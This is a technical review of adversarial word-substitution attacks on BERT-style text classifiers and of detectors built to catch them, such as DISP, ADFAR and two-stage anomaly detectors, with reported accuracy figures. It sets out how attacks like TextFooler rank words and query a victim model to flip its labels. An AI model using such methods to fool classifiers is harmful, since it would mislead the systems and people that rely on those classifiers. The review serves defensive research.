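# Learned discriminators for detecting adversarial word substitutions in text, and how far they depend on training-data statistics

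## Word substitution attacks and the information a detector can use

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news item. A word substitution attack makes a classifier err by replacing a few words with others of roughly the same meaning. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a widely used language model, labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. After an attack program changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", the classifier labels the text negative with 56.3% confidence.

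Most readers would notice "odoriferous", but other substitutions are harder to spot. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019), Ren, Deng and colleagues changed the predicted label of a headline about South Korea from science and technology to world news by replacing "nuclear" with "atomic". Replacing "funny" with "laughable" in a favourable film review changed its label to negative.

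Researchers have responded to these attacks with detectors that flag text that looks altered. Many are discriminators, auxiliary models trained to tell altered words or texts from clean ones. Some detectors use the classifier's training data, while others use only general knowledge of the language. People who have to protect a classifier that somebody else trained may not have its training data, so they need to know whether general knowledge is enough.

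### How an attack finds its words

The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. For a text x, it computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable label, F(x). Its confidence is the probability of that label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a text x′ for which F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim measures similarity of meaning and grammar and ε is a minimum set by the attacker. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the victim classified the original text correctly.

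TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, shows the usual loop. It begins by ranking the words by influence. For each word wᵢ it deletes the word and records how far the probability of the true label Y falls:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(x) − F_Y(x without wᵢ)

If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It skips words such as "the" and "none" and starts with the most influential word that remains. It lists up to 50 near-synonyms for that word and discards any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. It then runs the victim model on the sentence with each remaining candidate in place. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one among them that is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that gives the lowest confidence in the true label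 and moves on to the next word.

Much of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks the words to replace. On a set of short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Newer models have not proved more robust. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran TextFooler on undefended classifiers for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 6.6% for BERT, from 93.8% to 7.8% for RoBERTa, and from 95.2% to 8.6% for DeBERTa, a later model of the same family.

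*TextAttack* (2020), a software library by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, breaks an attack into a goal, a way of transforming words, a set of constraints and a search method. The best-known attacks differ mainly in where the replacements come from:

- The genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, breeds a population of altered texts, taking replacements from neighbouring word embeddings and using a language model to drop those that fit the context badly.
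- PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and replaces first the words that combine high influence with a damaging synonym.
- TextFooler takes the nearest neighbours of a word among embeddings adjusted to bring out synonyms.
- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hides a word and lets BERT propose what could stand there; it can also insert words.
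- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also takes BERT's proposals but leaves the original word visible while BERT makes them.

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Since "good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences, raw embeddings tend to put them close together too. The genetic attack and TextFooler therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

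Many detection experiments also include TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on similarity and grammar. These limits make it fail on most short texts. Yoo and colleagues obtained about 80 successful attacks from some 1,700 SST-2 sentences. Researchers are also still developing new attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents another genetic attack that draws its replacements from word embeddings.

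None of the five listed attacks needs access to the victim model's internals. They send it texts and use the probabilities it returns, often over many queries. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per review for film reviews of about 215 words. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) classes such attacks as black-box and score-based. A decision-based attack is also black-box but uses only the predicted label, while a white-box attack uses the victim's parameters and gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls a detector black-box if it can only query the victim, and white-box if it uses gradients or internal features.

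### Masked language models and word vectors in context

BERT is a masked language model. During training, typically 15% of the words are hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides. For any position in a sentence, the trained model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are whole words or fragments of rarer words.

Such a model predicts words that fit a gap, but they may not preserve the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well predict "bad" for the last word of "the food was good". BAE therefore uses a separate model to compare whole sentences, and discards candidates that move the sentence too far from the original. Li and colleagues leave the original word unmasked for a similar reason. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" is just as fluent. They still had to filter out antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers.

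Attacks such as BAE that choose words to fit their context are harder to detect because they leave fewer words that look out of place. Human raters on two datasets scored BAE's word replacements about 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.2 and 3.4 for TextFooler's and about 4.3 for the original texts.

Many detectors also use the vectors that BERT produces. An ordinary embedding gives "bank" the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. BERT computes each token's vector, 768 numbers long in the standard version, from the entire sentence, so the vector carries information about how the word relates to the words around it. A discriminator can feed that vector to a small classifier trained to output "altered" or "not altered", as DISP does in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues,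 2019). A victim built on BERT condenses the whole text into one vector just before it assigns a label, and the numbers in that vector are the victim's internal features.

### Detecting, correcting and retraining

A detector only decides whether a text has been altered. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, distinguish it from a corrector, which tries to restore the right label. The corrector's label replaces the victim model's only when the detector flags the text. They also distinguish attackers who know nothing about the detector from those who can query it and search for words that fool both the detector and the victim model. A detection rate means little without knowing which kind of attacker it was measured against.

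Correcting the label of a manipulated text is not always useful. Yoo and colleagues argue that a company that mines reviews for customers' opinions is better off discarding a manipulated review than correcting its label, because the company wants to learn about customers, not an attacker.

In adversarial training, the owner adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training set and retrains the victim. Early trials had limited success. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews, and the resulting classifier was almost perfect on those reviews but no more robust on new ones. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on the short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, and Ren and colleagues also reported a gain in robustness. A separate detector leaves the victim unchanged, which helps an owner who cannot retrain it or who fears losing accuracy on ordinary text.

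### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector examines 100 attacked and 100 clean texts, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked texts | 80 | 20 |
| Clean texts | 10 | 90 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacked texts that the detector flags (here 80%). The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags (10%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that were attacked (80 out of 90, or 88.9%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (84.2%).

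All four numbers depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked text gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

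Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are. Give the same detector 10,000 clean texts and 100 attacked ones, and it raises 1,000 false alarms alongside 80 correct ones. Precision drops to 7.4%, although neither rate has moved. Experiments usually avoid this situation by testing on roughly equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. With equal numbers and a false positive rate fixed at 10%, F1 follows directly from the true positive rate t, as 2t/(t + 1.1), and adds no information of its own. The results of Yoo and colleagues fit the formula: a true positive rate of 96.6% goes with an F1 of 93.5%. (Their written definition of the true positive rate describes precision, but the figures make sense only as recall.)

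Figures from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count different things. Zhou and colleagues computed precision, recall and F1 over single words, while most later papers use whole texts. Experimenters also usually keep only successful attacks, though a deployed detector would receive failed ones too.

### What a detector has to be given

A detector described as needing "no data" may still use the victim model's training set. Zhu and colleagues list FGWS, the word-frequency detector of Mozes and colleagues, among the data-free methods, but it uses word counts from that training set, and Mozes and colleagues tuned it on validation texts they had attacked themselves. Yoo and colleagues mark their own detector as needing no training data because their comparison considers only attacked text, but the detector's parameters come from the victim's training set. Detectors use six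 kinds of information, and needing the training distribution means something different for each.

*Word counts from the victim's training set* are a list of words and numbers, without sentences or labels, so an owner could share them while keeping the texts private. A word's frequency in that particular collection matters, because an everyday English word may be rare there or never occur. A word that never occurs is out-of-vocabulary for that victim.

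A detector may need clean text from its task to learn from, such as unaltered film reviews for a film review detector. The reviews should come from the same kind of source as the victim model's training set but need not be the same ones, so a newly gathered collection could in principle replace a lost one.

To get attacked text from a known attack, someone runs the attack on clean text, normally querying a victim model. This can be slow: Yoo and colleagues report up to 44 hours for 5,000 long film reviews with TF-adj. The resulting text also reflects only the attack that produced it. A discriminator trained on WordNet synonyms has seen no examples of substitutions proposed by BERT, even if it detects WordNet substitutions well.

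A detector that uses the victim's internal features on its training data depends most heavily on that data, since it needs both the training texts and white-box access to the victim. Yoo and colleagues assume that the defender has both. This assumption is reasonable for the company that trained the classifier but does not hold for a customer who rents it through an online interface. The features are also specific to one version of the victim, so the owner must recompute them after retraining it.

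*A model pretrained on general text*, such as GPT-2, can score how improbable a text is without information about the victim model or its task. Its scores still depend on the distribution of the general corpus it was trained on, so it may assign a lower probability to an unaltered but specialised text than to a smoothly altered one.

*Clean examples for setting the alarm threshold.* Even a detector that learns nothing from the task needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. Mozes and colleagues chose theirs so that the detector flagged at most 10% of the clean validation texts. Zhu and colleagues, whose detector requires no training on the task, also describe setting its threshold on a validation set. The clean examples should resemble the texts the detector will receive in use, which may differ from the victim classifier's training texts. If users begin to write differently, the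 false positive rate can change even if the detector and classifier stay the same.

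## A discriminator that judges each word: DISP

Work on learned discriminators for word substitutions began with DISP ("learning to discriminate perturbations"), which Zhou and colleagues presented at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2019. DISP repairs text before it reaches the victim classifier. One model decides whether each word has been altered, and a second model proposes a replacement for each flagged word.

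Zhou and colleagues believed that DISP was the first defence of language models that did not require retraining the victim. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) had presented a narrower one a few months earlier in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, which placed a word recognition model in front of a classifier to undo misspellings. A single well-chosen character edit cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recognition model restored it to 75%. A dictionary can expose many misspellings, but a synonym is spelled correctly, so a defence against word substitutions has to judge whether each word fits its context.

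### Making altered words to learn from

To learn this, a discriminator needs examples of altered and unaltered words. Zhou and colleagues made them by editing the task's own training texts in five ways. They illustrated the edits on the last word of a favourable sentence from SST-2, "Old-form moviemaking at its best":

| Edit | What it does | "best" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | adds a character | beast |
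| Deletion | removes a character | bet |
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring characters | bets |
| Random | puts in a word drawn at random | aggrandize |
| Embed | puts in one of the ten nearest words in an embedding space | way |

The embed edit comes closest to a real word substitution attack, since TextFooler and the genetic attack also look for replacements among neighbouring embeddings. But it is much cruder, because Zhou and colleagues used ordinary fastText embeddings, which were not adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms, and they describe no check on grammar or meaning. As a result, the edit can replace "best" with "way".

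The program that makes the edits also labels the words, so nobody has to label them by hand. In "Old-form moviemaking at its way", the substituted word "way" gets the label 1 and every other word gets 0. Zhou and colleagues drew new edits for each pass through the training texts, so the same sentence could appear again with a different word changed. The instructions published with the code, *BERT Defender* by joey1993, set 25 passes for SST-2.

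This procedure ignores the sentiment labels in the victim's training data, and Zhou and colleagues describe no queries to the victim at this stage. It needs clean text and a decision about which edits to imitate. They took the text from the training sets of SST-2 (67,349 sentences) and IMDb (25,000 full-length film reviews), the same sets that had trained the victims. Other film reviews could in principle have worked, and a DISP trained on IMDb did protect an SST-2 classifier almost as well.

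### Scoring each word

The discriminator runs the whole text through BERT, which produces a vector Tᵢ of 768 numbers for each token i. A logistic regression then computes two scores from that vector, one for "unaltered" (c = 0) and one for "altered" (c = 1):

yᵢ(c) = w_c · Tᵢ + b_c

Here w_c is a list of 768 learned weights and b_c is a learned constant. DISP flags the token if yᵢ(1) is larger than yᵢ(0). The softmax function turns the two scores into a probability that the token is altered:

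pᵢ = exp(yᵢ(1)) / [exp(yᵢ(0)) + exp(yᵢ(1))]

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true labels zᵢ:

L = −Σᵢ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

An altered word adds 0.11 to the loss if the discriminator gives it a 0.9 probability of being altered, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections. Choosing the larger of the two scores is equivalent to flagging words at a 50% threshold. A user could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but Zhou and colleagues report results only at 50%.

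### Replacing a flagged word

Deleting the flagged words would leave broken sentences, which a classifier handles badly. A language model could fill the gaps, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it needs a lot of training text to find the exact word. They assume any word of similar meaning is good enough. Their second model, the embedding estimator, therefore predicts a point in the embedding space, and DISP inserts the word nearest to it.

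The estimator takes a window of five tokens centred on the flagged word. It replaces the flagged word with a mask token, then multiplies BERT's vector at that position by a learned matrix to get 300 numbers, the size of a fastText embedding. Zhou and colleagues trained it by sliding the window over the clean texts and minimising the mean squared error between the predicted embedding and the masked word's real embedding, so this step needs no attacked text.

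A brute-force search for the nearest word would compare the prediction with all of the roughly two million embeddings in the collection. DISP uses a faster approximate search that Malkov and Yashunin (2016) describe in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*. This method arranges the embeddings in a stack of graphs that link close neighbours. The bottom graph contains all the embeddings, and each higher one contains a much smaller random selection with longer links. A search starts at the top, where a few long steps lead to the right region, and then moves down through the lower graphs. Search time grows only logarithmically with the number of embeddings.

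Suppose that an attacker deletes a letter from the sentence about old-form moviemaking, leaving "Old-form moviemaking at its bet". The discriminator flags "bet" because it uses a vector that also reflects the surrounding words, whereas a spelling checker that looks at words one by one would accept it. The estimator then receives "at its", a mask marker and the full stop (the sentence ends there, so the window is one token short). The word nearest to the estimator's prediction is "best", and the victim labels the repaired sentence as positive.

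If the attacker had written "way" or "aggrandize" instead, the masked window and the replacement would have been the same. When the attacker changes a single word, the choice of substitute affects only whether the discriminator flags it.

The narrow window causes some of DISP's failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "My reaction in a word: disappointment", with the last word misspelled. The discriminator flagged the misspelling, but the window around it held only "word", a colon and a full stop, none of which indicates sentiment. DISP replaced the misspelled word with "that", and the victim labelled the review as positive. In a second example, "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", three words were misspelled. DISP restored "painfully" but changed "funny" to "silly" and "bad" to "one", and the victim labelled the favourable review as negative.

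Squared error also causes a problem because it is lowest when the estimator predicts the average embedding of all the words that could fill the gap. If "good" and "bad" both fit, the average lies between them. Ordinary embeddings already place these two words close together, so the word nearest to the prediction may have the wrong sentiment.

### How many altered words the discriminator finds

Counted over single words, these are the discriminator's results for the two kinds of word substitution:

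| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, random word | 84.1% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| SST-2, neighbouring word | 48.3% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| IMDb, random word | 52.3% | 38.8% | 44.5% |
| IMDb, neighbouring word | 20.2% | 20.6% | 20.4% |

Character edits were easier to detect than word substitutions, with F1 between 89% and 93% on SST-2 and between 61% and 65% on IMDb. A spelling corrector, the only other method in this comparison, had an F1 of about 16% on word substitutions in SST-2 and less than 2% in IMDb.

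A random word such as "aggrandize" usually breaks the grammar of its sentence, while a neighbouring word tends to occur in similar contexts to the original. Real attacks also choose replacements close to the original, so the results for neighbouring words better indicate how DISP would perform against them. In that test, about half of DISP's flags were correct on SST-2 and only a fifth on IMDb.

### Why long texts are harder

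Text length explains much of the gap between the two datasets. Suppose an attacker changes one word per text and a discriminator wrongly flags 1% of unaltered words. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so 18 are unaltered and the discriminator would raise 0.18 false flags per sentence. IMDb reviews average 262 words, so it would raise about 2.6 per review. Even if the discriminator caught every altered word, its precision would be 85% on the sentences and 28% on the reviews.

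The spelling corrector, for example, found 94% of the words with an inserted letter in both datasets, but its precision was 51% on SST-2 and 4% on IMDb. If each test text had one altered word, as in the example test file that *BERT Defender* describes, the corrector made 0.9 false corrections per SST-2 sentence and about 21 per IMDb review.

The same calculation for DISP and neighbouring words gives 0.6 false flags per SST-2 sentence and 0.8 per IMDb review, or 3.3% and 0.3% of unaltered words. DISP was therefore about a tenth as likely to flag an unaltered word in a review as in a sentence, but its precision was less than half as high on reviews.

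Recall also fell, from 55% to 21%. The rarity of altered words in training would explain this. If every training review contained one altered word, a discriminator with the lowest possible cross-entropy would flag a word only if its context vector was more than 261 times as likely for an altered word as for an unaltered one. Few synonyms stand out that strongly from their context. For SST-2 sentences, a factor of 18 would be enough.

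### Accuracy after the repair

A classifier's owner mainly cares whether it assigns the right label in the end. To test this, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each test text and kept one that changed the label assigned by BERT, the classifier under attack. If none did, they kept the version that left BERT least confident. The test sets therefore include many failed attacks.

Across the five kinds of edit, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.3% to 63.5%, and DISP raised it to 80.8%. On IMDb it fell from 94.3% to 85.7%, and DISP raised it to 93.1%. The attack was more limited on IMDb, where 50 single-word edits can change at most 50 of about 262 words. On clean text, DISP left accuracy at 92.3% on SST-2 and lowered it slightly on IMDb, from 94.3% to 93.8%. DISP also beat both forms of adversarial training that Zhou and colleagues tried, the better of which reached 78.9% on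 SST-2 and 88.6% on IMDb. Running the spelling corrector before DISP raised accuracy to 85.0% on SST-2 but lowered it to 90.9% on IMDb, as expected given how many false corrections it makes in long reviews.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how well DISP would do with perfect replacements. They kept the discriminator's flags but restored the original word at each one, which raised accuracy on SST-2 from 80.8% with the estimator's words to 84.3%. A better estimator could therefore add at most 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy on clean text is another 8 points higher, and that gap comes from altered words that the discriminator missed. When the substitutes are neighbouring words, perfect replacements would add 1.4 points, and missed words account for 13.

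The IMDb results are harder to understand. Substituting neighbouring words lowered BERT's accuracy by 8.2 points, and DISP restored 7.3 of them, or 90%, although its discriminator found only 21% of the altered words. On SST-2, the discriminator found 55% of the altered words and DISP restored 46% of the lost accuracy, which is easier to understand. Zhou and colleagues attribute the good results on IMDb to the richer context in long reviews, but context cannot help DISP replace a word that its discriminator never flagged.

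One possible explanation is that attacked texts often lie so close to the boundary between two labels that changing almost any word can restore the original label. Zhu and colleagues later built a detector on a related idea, that successful attacks are fragile. Mozes and colleagues recorded a case consistent with this explanation, in which they gave DISP the film review containing "impertinent" and "odoriferous". DISP needlessly changed "a" to "the", replaced "impertinent" with "little" and left "odoriferous" alone, yet the victim model went back to "positive" with 79.3% confidence. If this explanation is right, accuracy after repair is a poor measure of how well a discriminator locates altered words.

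### Simple edits and optimised attacks

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on new texts but altered them with the same five kinds of edit used in training, so the results leave open how it would handle replacements from WordNet or BERT. The edits were also weak by the standards of real attacks. Zhou and colleagues picked the most damaging of 50 versions, whereas TextFooler keeps adding substitutions to the same text until the label flips. DISP still outperformed the other single methods in most cases when they varied the number of altered words, but adding more edits is not the same as searching for a combination that works.

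Many of the edits also don't meet the usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires the edit to preserve the text's meaning. "Old-form moviemaking at its way" is no longer praise, and a classifier that changes its label has not clearly made a mistake. The problem is clearest in a further test on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. One edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. But putting a random word into an acceptable sentence often makes it unacceptable, and then BERT's new label is correct.

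Two later studies give some idea of how the approach copes with optimised attacks. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, adapted the published code and measured BERT's accuracy under TextFooler with and without DISP. They used SST-2, IMDb, the short film reviews known as MR, and MNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another:

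| Dataset | Clean text, BERT alone | Clean text, with DISP | TextFooler, BERT alone | TextFooler, with DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1% | 91.6% | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| IMDb | 92.4% | 91.7% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| MR | 86.2% | 82.0% | 16.9% | 42.2% |
| MNLI | 84.0% | 76.3% | 11.3% | 35.1% |

DISP clearly helped against an attack much stronger than those it was designed for. Zhu and colleagues write that detectors trained on attacked examples often struggle with attacks that were not in their training data. These figures suggest that DISP loses only some of its effectiveness in that situation, at least for sentiment. On MR and MNLI, however, about half of the attacks still succeeded, and unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy on clean text by 4 to 8 points. DISP's two extra BERT models also tripled the number of parameters, from 110 million to 330 million, and the time per MR review rose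 from 15.7 to 38.9 milliseconds. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) leaves DISP out of its comparison because the implementation would not run.

In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) trained a discriminator of the same design, with BERT vectors and a logistic regression for each token, directly on optimised attacks. They used eleven attack programs, including TextFooler, BAE and the genetic attack, on sentiment and abuse classifiers. The discriminator's F1 was 74%, compared with 53% for random guessing. This score averages the results for altered and unaltered words, so it is not comparable with DISP's scores, which count only altered words.

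Their examples show a weakness of judging words by context vectors. After an attack changed "Vile and tacky" to "Hateful and dorky", the discriminator flagged all three words, including the unchanged "and". Since each vector reflects the entire sentence, an odd word also affects its neighbours' vectors. In tweets full of user names and links, the discriminator missed most of the altered words.

### From flagged words to an alarm for the whole text

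An owner who wants to reject attacked texts rather than repair them needs one decision per text. The simplest rule is to reject any text with at least one flagged word, but the false-alarm rate then grows with the length of the text. If a discriminator wrongly flags a share q of unaltered words, and its errors are independent, it will reject a clean text of n words with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1%, it would reject 17% of clean 19-word sentences and 93% of clean 262-word reviews. These figures would be somewhat lower if false flags clustered, as in "Hateful and dorky".

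Bao and colleagues tested this rule with DISP on 500 clean and 500 attacked texts from each of two datasets. On MR, it caught 92.0% of the attacked texts with a precision of 68.0%, which means it also rejected about 43% of the clean ones. On SST-2, its recall was slightly higher and its precision lower. MR reviews average 20 words, so a false alarm rate of only 2.8% per word is enough to reject about 43% of clean reviews. To reject no more than 10% of clean texts, the discriminator could wrongly flag at most one word in 190 on reviews this short, and one in about 2,500 on reviews as long as those in IMDb.

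## Discriminators that judge the whole text

DISP's false alarms pile up in long texts because it makes a separate decision about every word. A discriminator can make one decision per text instead. Each training example then needs a single label, "attacked" or "clean", which whoever ran the attack already knows. BERT puts a marker token in front of every text, and classifiers built on BERT usually derive their label from that token's vector, h₀. A detector can do the same:

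(p_clean, p_attacked) = softmax(W·h₀ + b)

Here W holds two rows of learned weights and b two learned constants. The output doesn't indicate which words the attacker changed.

### A detector inside the victim classifier

Bao and colleagues built this kind of detector into the victim model. In their system, ADFAR (Anomaly Detection with Frequency-Aware Randomization), one BERT model passes h₀ to two small output layers. One assigns the usual label, such as positive or negative, and the other classifies the text as attacked or not. If the second layer detects no attack, ADFAR keeps the label. Otherwise, it rewords the text at random, runs the model again and uses the new label.

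The rewording has three steps:

1. ADFAR selects all words with a count below 200 in a public frequency dictionary (about 5,500 of its 50,000 words). It adds random words until it has selected 30% of the text, then drops function words such as "the".
2. For each selected word, it finds the 20 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings and keeps the 10 most frequent.
3. It replaces the word with one of these, chosen at random.

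ADFAR favours frequent words because Mozes and colleagues observed that attacks tend to insert rare ones. Choosing at random also hampers the attacker's search, which relies on small changes in the victim's probabilities. The dictionary covers general English, so this step needs no word counts from the victim's training set.

The rest of ADFAR also depends heavily on that training set. Rewording can produce phrases like "as thinking provoking as it is funny, scary and gloomy", which the classifier has to learn to handle. Bao and colleagues therefore ran TextFooler on the training texts, added the attacked versions to the originals, and made a reworded copy of the whole collection. The label layer was trained on all of these texts, but the detection layer only on those from before rewording. Training minimised the sum of the two layers' cross-entropy losses. ADFAR therefore requires labelled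 training data and a retrained classifier, whereas DISP doesn't use the labels and leaves the classifier it protects unchanged.

Bao and colleagues compared ADFAR with DISP and with SAFER, a defence that averages the victim's predictions over randomly reworded copies of each text. These are the accuracies for SAFER and ADFAR:

| Dataset | Clean text, SAFER | Clean text, ADFAR | TextFooler, SAFER | TextFooler, ADFAR |
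|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 79.0% | 86.6% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| SST-2 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| IMDb | 91.3% | 92.8% | 88.1% | 89.2% |
| MNLI | 82.1% | 82.6% | 54.7% | 67.8% |

Under attack, ADFAR was more accurate than DISP on all four datasets, by 5 points on SST-2 and by 33 on MNLI. Its accuracy on clean text stayed within 1.4 points of undefended BERT's. It was faster than DISP, at 18.1 milliseconds per MR review, because it needs no extra BERT models.

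ADFAR's detection layer caught 84.0% of attacked MR reviews with 90.1% precision, which implies false alarms on about 9% of clean reviews. DISP caught more attacked reviews but raised nearly five times as many false alarms. On SST-2, ADFAR caught 90.0% of attacked sentences and raised false alarms on about 12% of clean ones.

Most of ADFAR's robustness comes from the rewording. On MR, adversarial training alone gave 34.6% accuracy under TextFooler, and rewording every text raised this to 72.8%. Adding the detector lowered it to 66.0%, because attacked texts that the detector misses are not reworded, but raised accuracy on clean text from 85.0% to 86.6%. The detector therefore improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 19% of incoming texts are attacked, or 16% for SST-2. Most classifier owners would expect far fewer attacks, so the detector is probably worthwhile.

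ADFAR also worked against two attacks it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy on MR was 74.2% under PWWS and 70.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 34.2% and 21.3% for undefended BERT. Bao and colleagues don't report how many of these attacks the detection layer detected, but it must have been a fair number, because ADFAR rewords only flagged texts.

### A separate detector, trained in two stages

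Members of the same group then separated the detector from the victim model. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a second BERT model solely to output the probability that a text has been attacked. They call this probability the anomaly score and flag the text when it exceeds 0.5.

Training has two stages. In the first, a program edits the training texts in the style of a given attack. To imitate TextFooler, for example, it replaces some words with synonyms from WordNet. The program does not check whether the edits fool the victim model, so this stage needs clean text but no victim. In the second stage, the detector trains on attacks run against the victim on the same texts. This order is meant to teach the detector to recognise edited text in general before it learns to recognise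 the edits that fool the victim.

Wang and colleagues trained a detector for each combination of attack and dataset. For the two word substitution attacks, the true and false positive rates were:

| Dataset | TextFooler, true positives | TextFooler, false positives | BERT-Attack, true positives | BERT-Attack, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.2% | 3.8% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| SST-2 | 90.6% | 18.9% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
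| IMDb | 83.6% | 2.6% | 87.2% | 3.2% |
| MNLI | 87.6% | 11.0% | 86.4% | 13.0% |

F1 hides much of the variation in this table. For TextFooler it is 87.2% on MR and 86.5% on SST-2, although the detector raised five times as many false alarms on SST-2. If there were 100 clean texts for every attacked one, about 17% of the alarms on MR would be correct, and fewer than 5% of those on SST-2. Even though both datasets consist of short excerpts from film reviews, an owner could not have guessed the false positive rate on one from the rate on the other.

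The IMDb results show the advantage of making one decision per text. These reviews average 215 words, yet the TextFooler detector wrongly flagged only 2.6% of them. To match this, a word-by-word discriminator could wrongly flag no more than about one word in 8,000.

In one example, the detector gave an anomaly score of 0.3% to a reviewer's sentence praising a film for how closely it "matched the spirit of a man and his work". TextFooler's version, in which the film "confronted the esprit of a fella and his cooperate", scored 98.7%. BERT-Attack's version, which used more ordinary words but ended on a stray "because", scored 98.3%.

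### One detector per attack or one for all

A detector trained on one attack is useful only if the owner can guess which attack to expect. In a companion study, Wang and colleagues therefore compared "specific" detectors, each trained on one attack and one dataset, with a single "general" detector. They trained the general one on texts from all four datasets and on four attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug (which misspells words) and SCPN (which paraphrases whole sentences). They then tested it on three further attacks, including the genetic attack. Each test used 500 attacked and 500 clean texts. The shares of attacked texts caught were:

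| Attack and detector | MR | SST-2 | IMDb | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, specific | 75.0% | 90.2% | 86.6% | 84.0% |
| TextFooler, general | 81.8% | 89.6% | 83.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Attack, specific | 70.7% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| BERT-Attack, general | 75.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Genetic attack (not in training), general | 79.8% | 76.2% | 70.9% | 86.2% |

Across the four attacks used in training, the general detector was more accurate than the specific one in 10 of 15 comparisons. It therefore lost little accuracy by covering several attacks, and may have gained some from the larger training set. Its detection rate was lower for the genetic attack's texts than for TextFooler's, by about 2 percentage points on MR and MNLI, 13 on SST-2 and 12 on IMDb.

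However, small differences in these results mean little. The general detector should have the same false positive rate on SST-2 for every attack, because the clean texts come from the same source. But the published accuracies imply rates from 1.2% to 8.8%, which is more variation than random samples of 500 texts would normally produce.

The genetic attack is also fairly similar to the training attacks, since it draws its replacements from the same kind of embeddings as TextFooler. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of the same kind produce similar texts, which may limit how far the result generalises. Another new attack generates whole sentences with a neural network, as does SCPN, one of the training attacks. The general detector caught 84% to 87% of the new attack's texts on the three short-text datasets. In every test, the detector had been trained on clean text from the same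 dataset, so the results do not show how it would perform on a new kind of text.

The companion study also skips the artificial first stage and trains its specific detectors only on attacks on the victim. On the two word-substitution attacks, their F1 averaged less than one point below that of the two-stage detectors, which did better in six of eight cases. Artificial edits therefore seem to add little once real attacks are available. Neither study reports how well a detector trained on artificial edits alone would do, which would matter more to an owner who can't run attacks on the victim.

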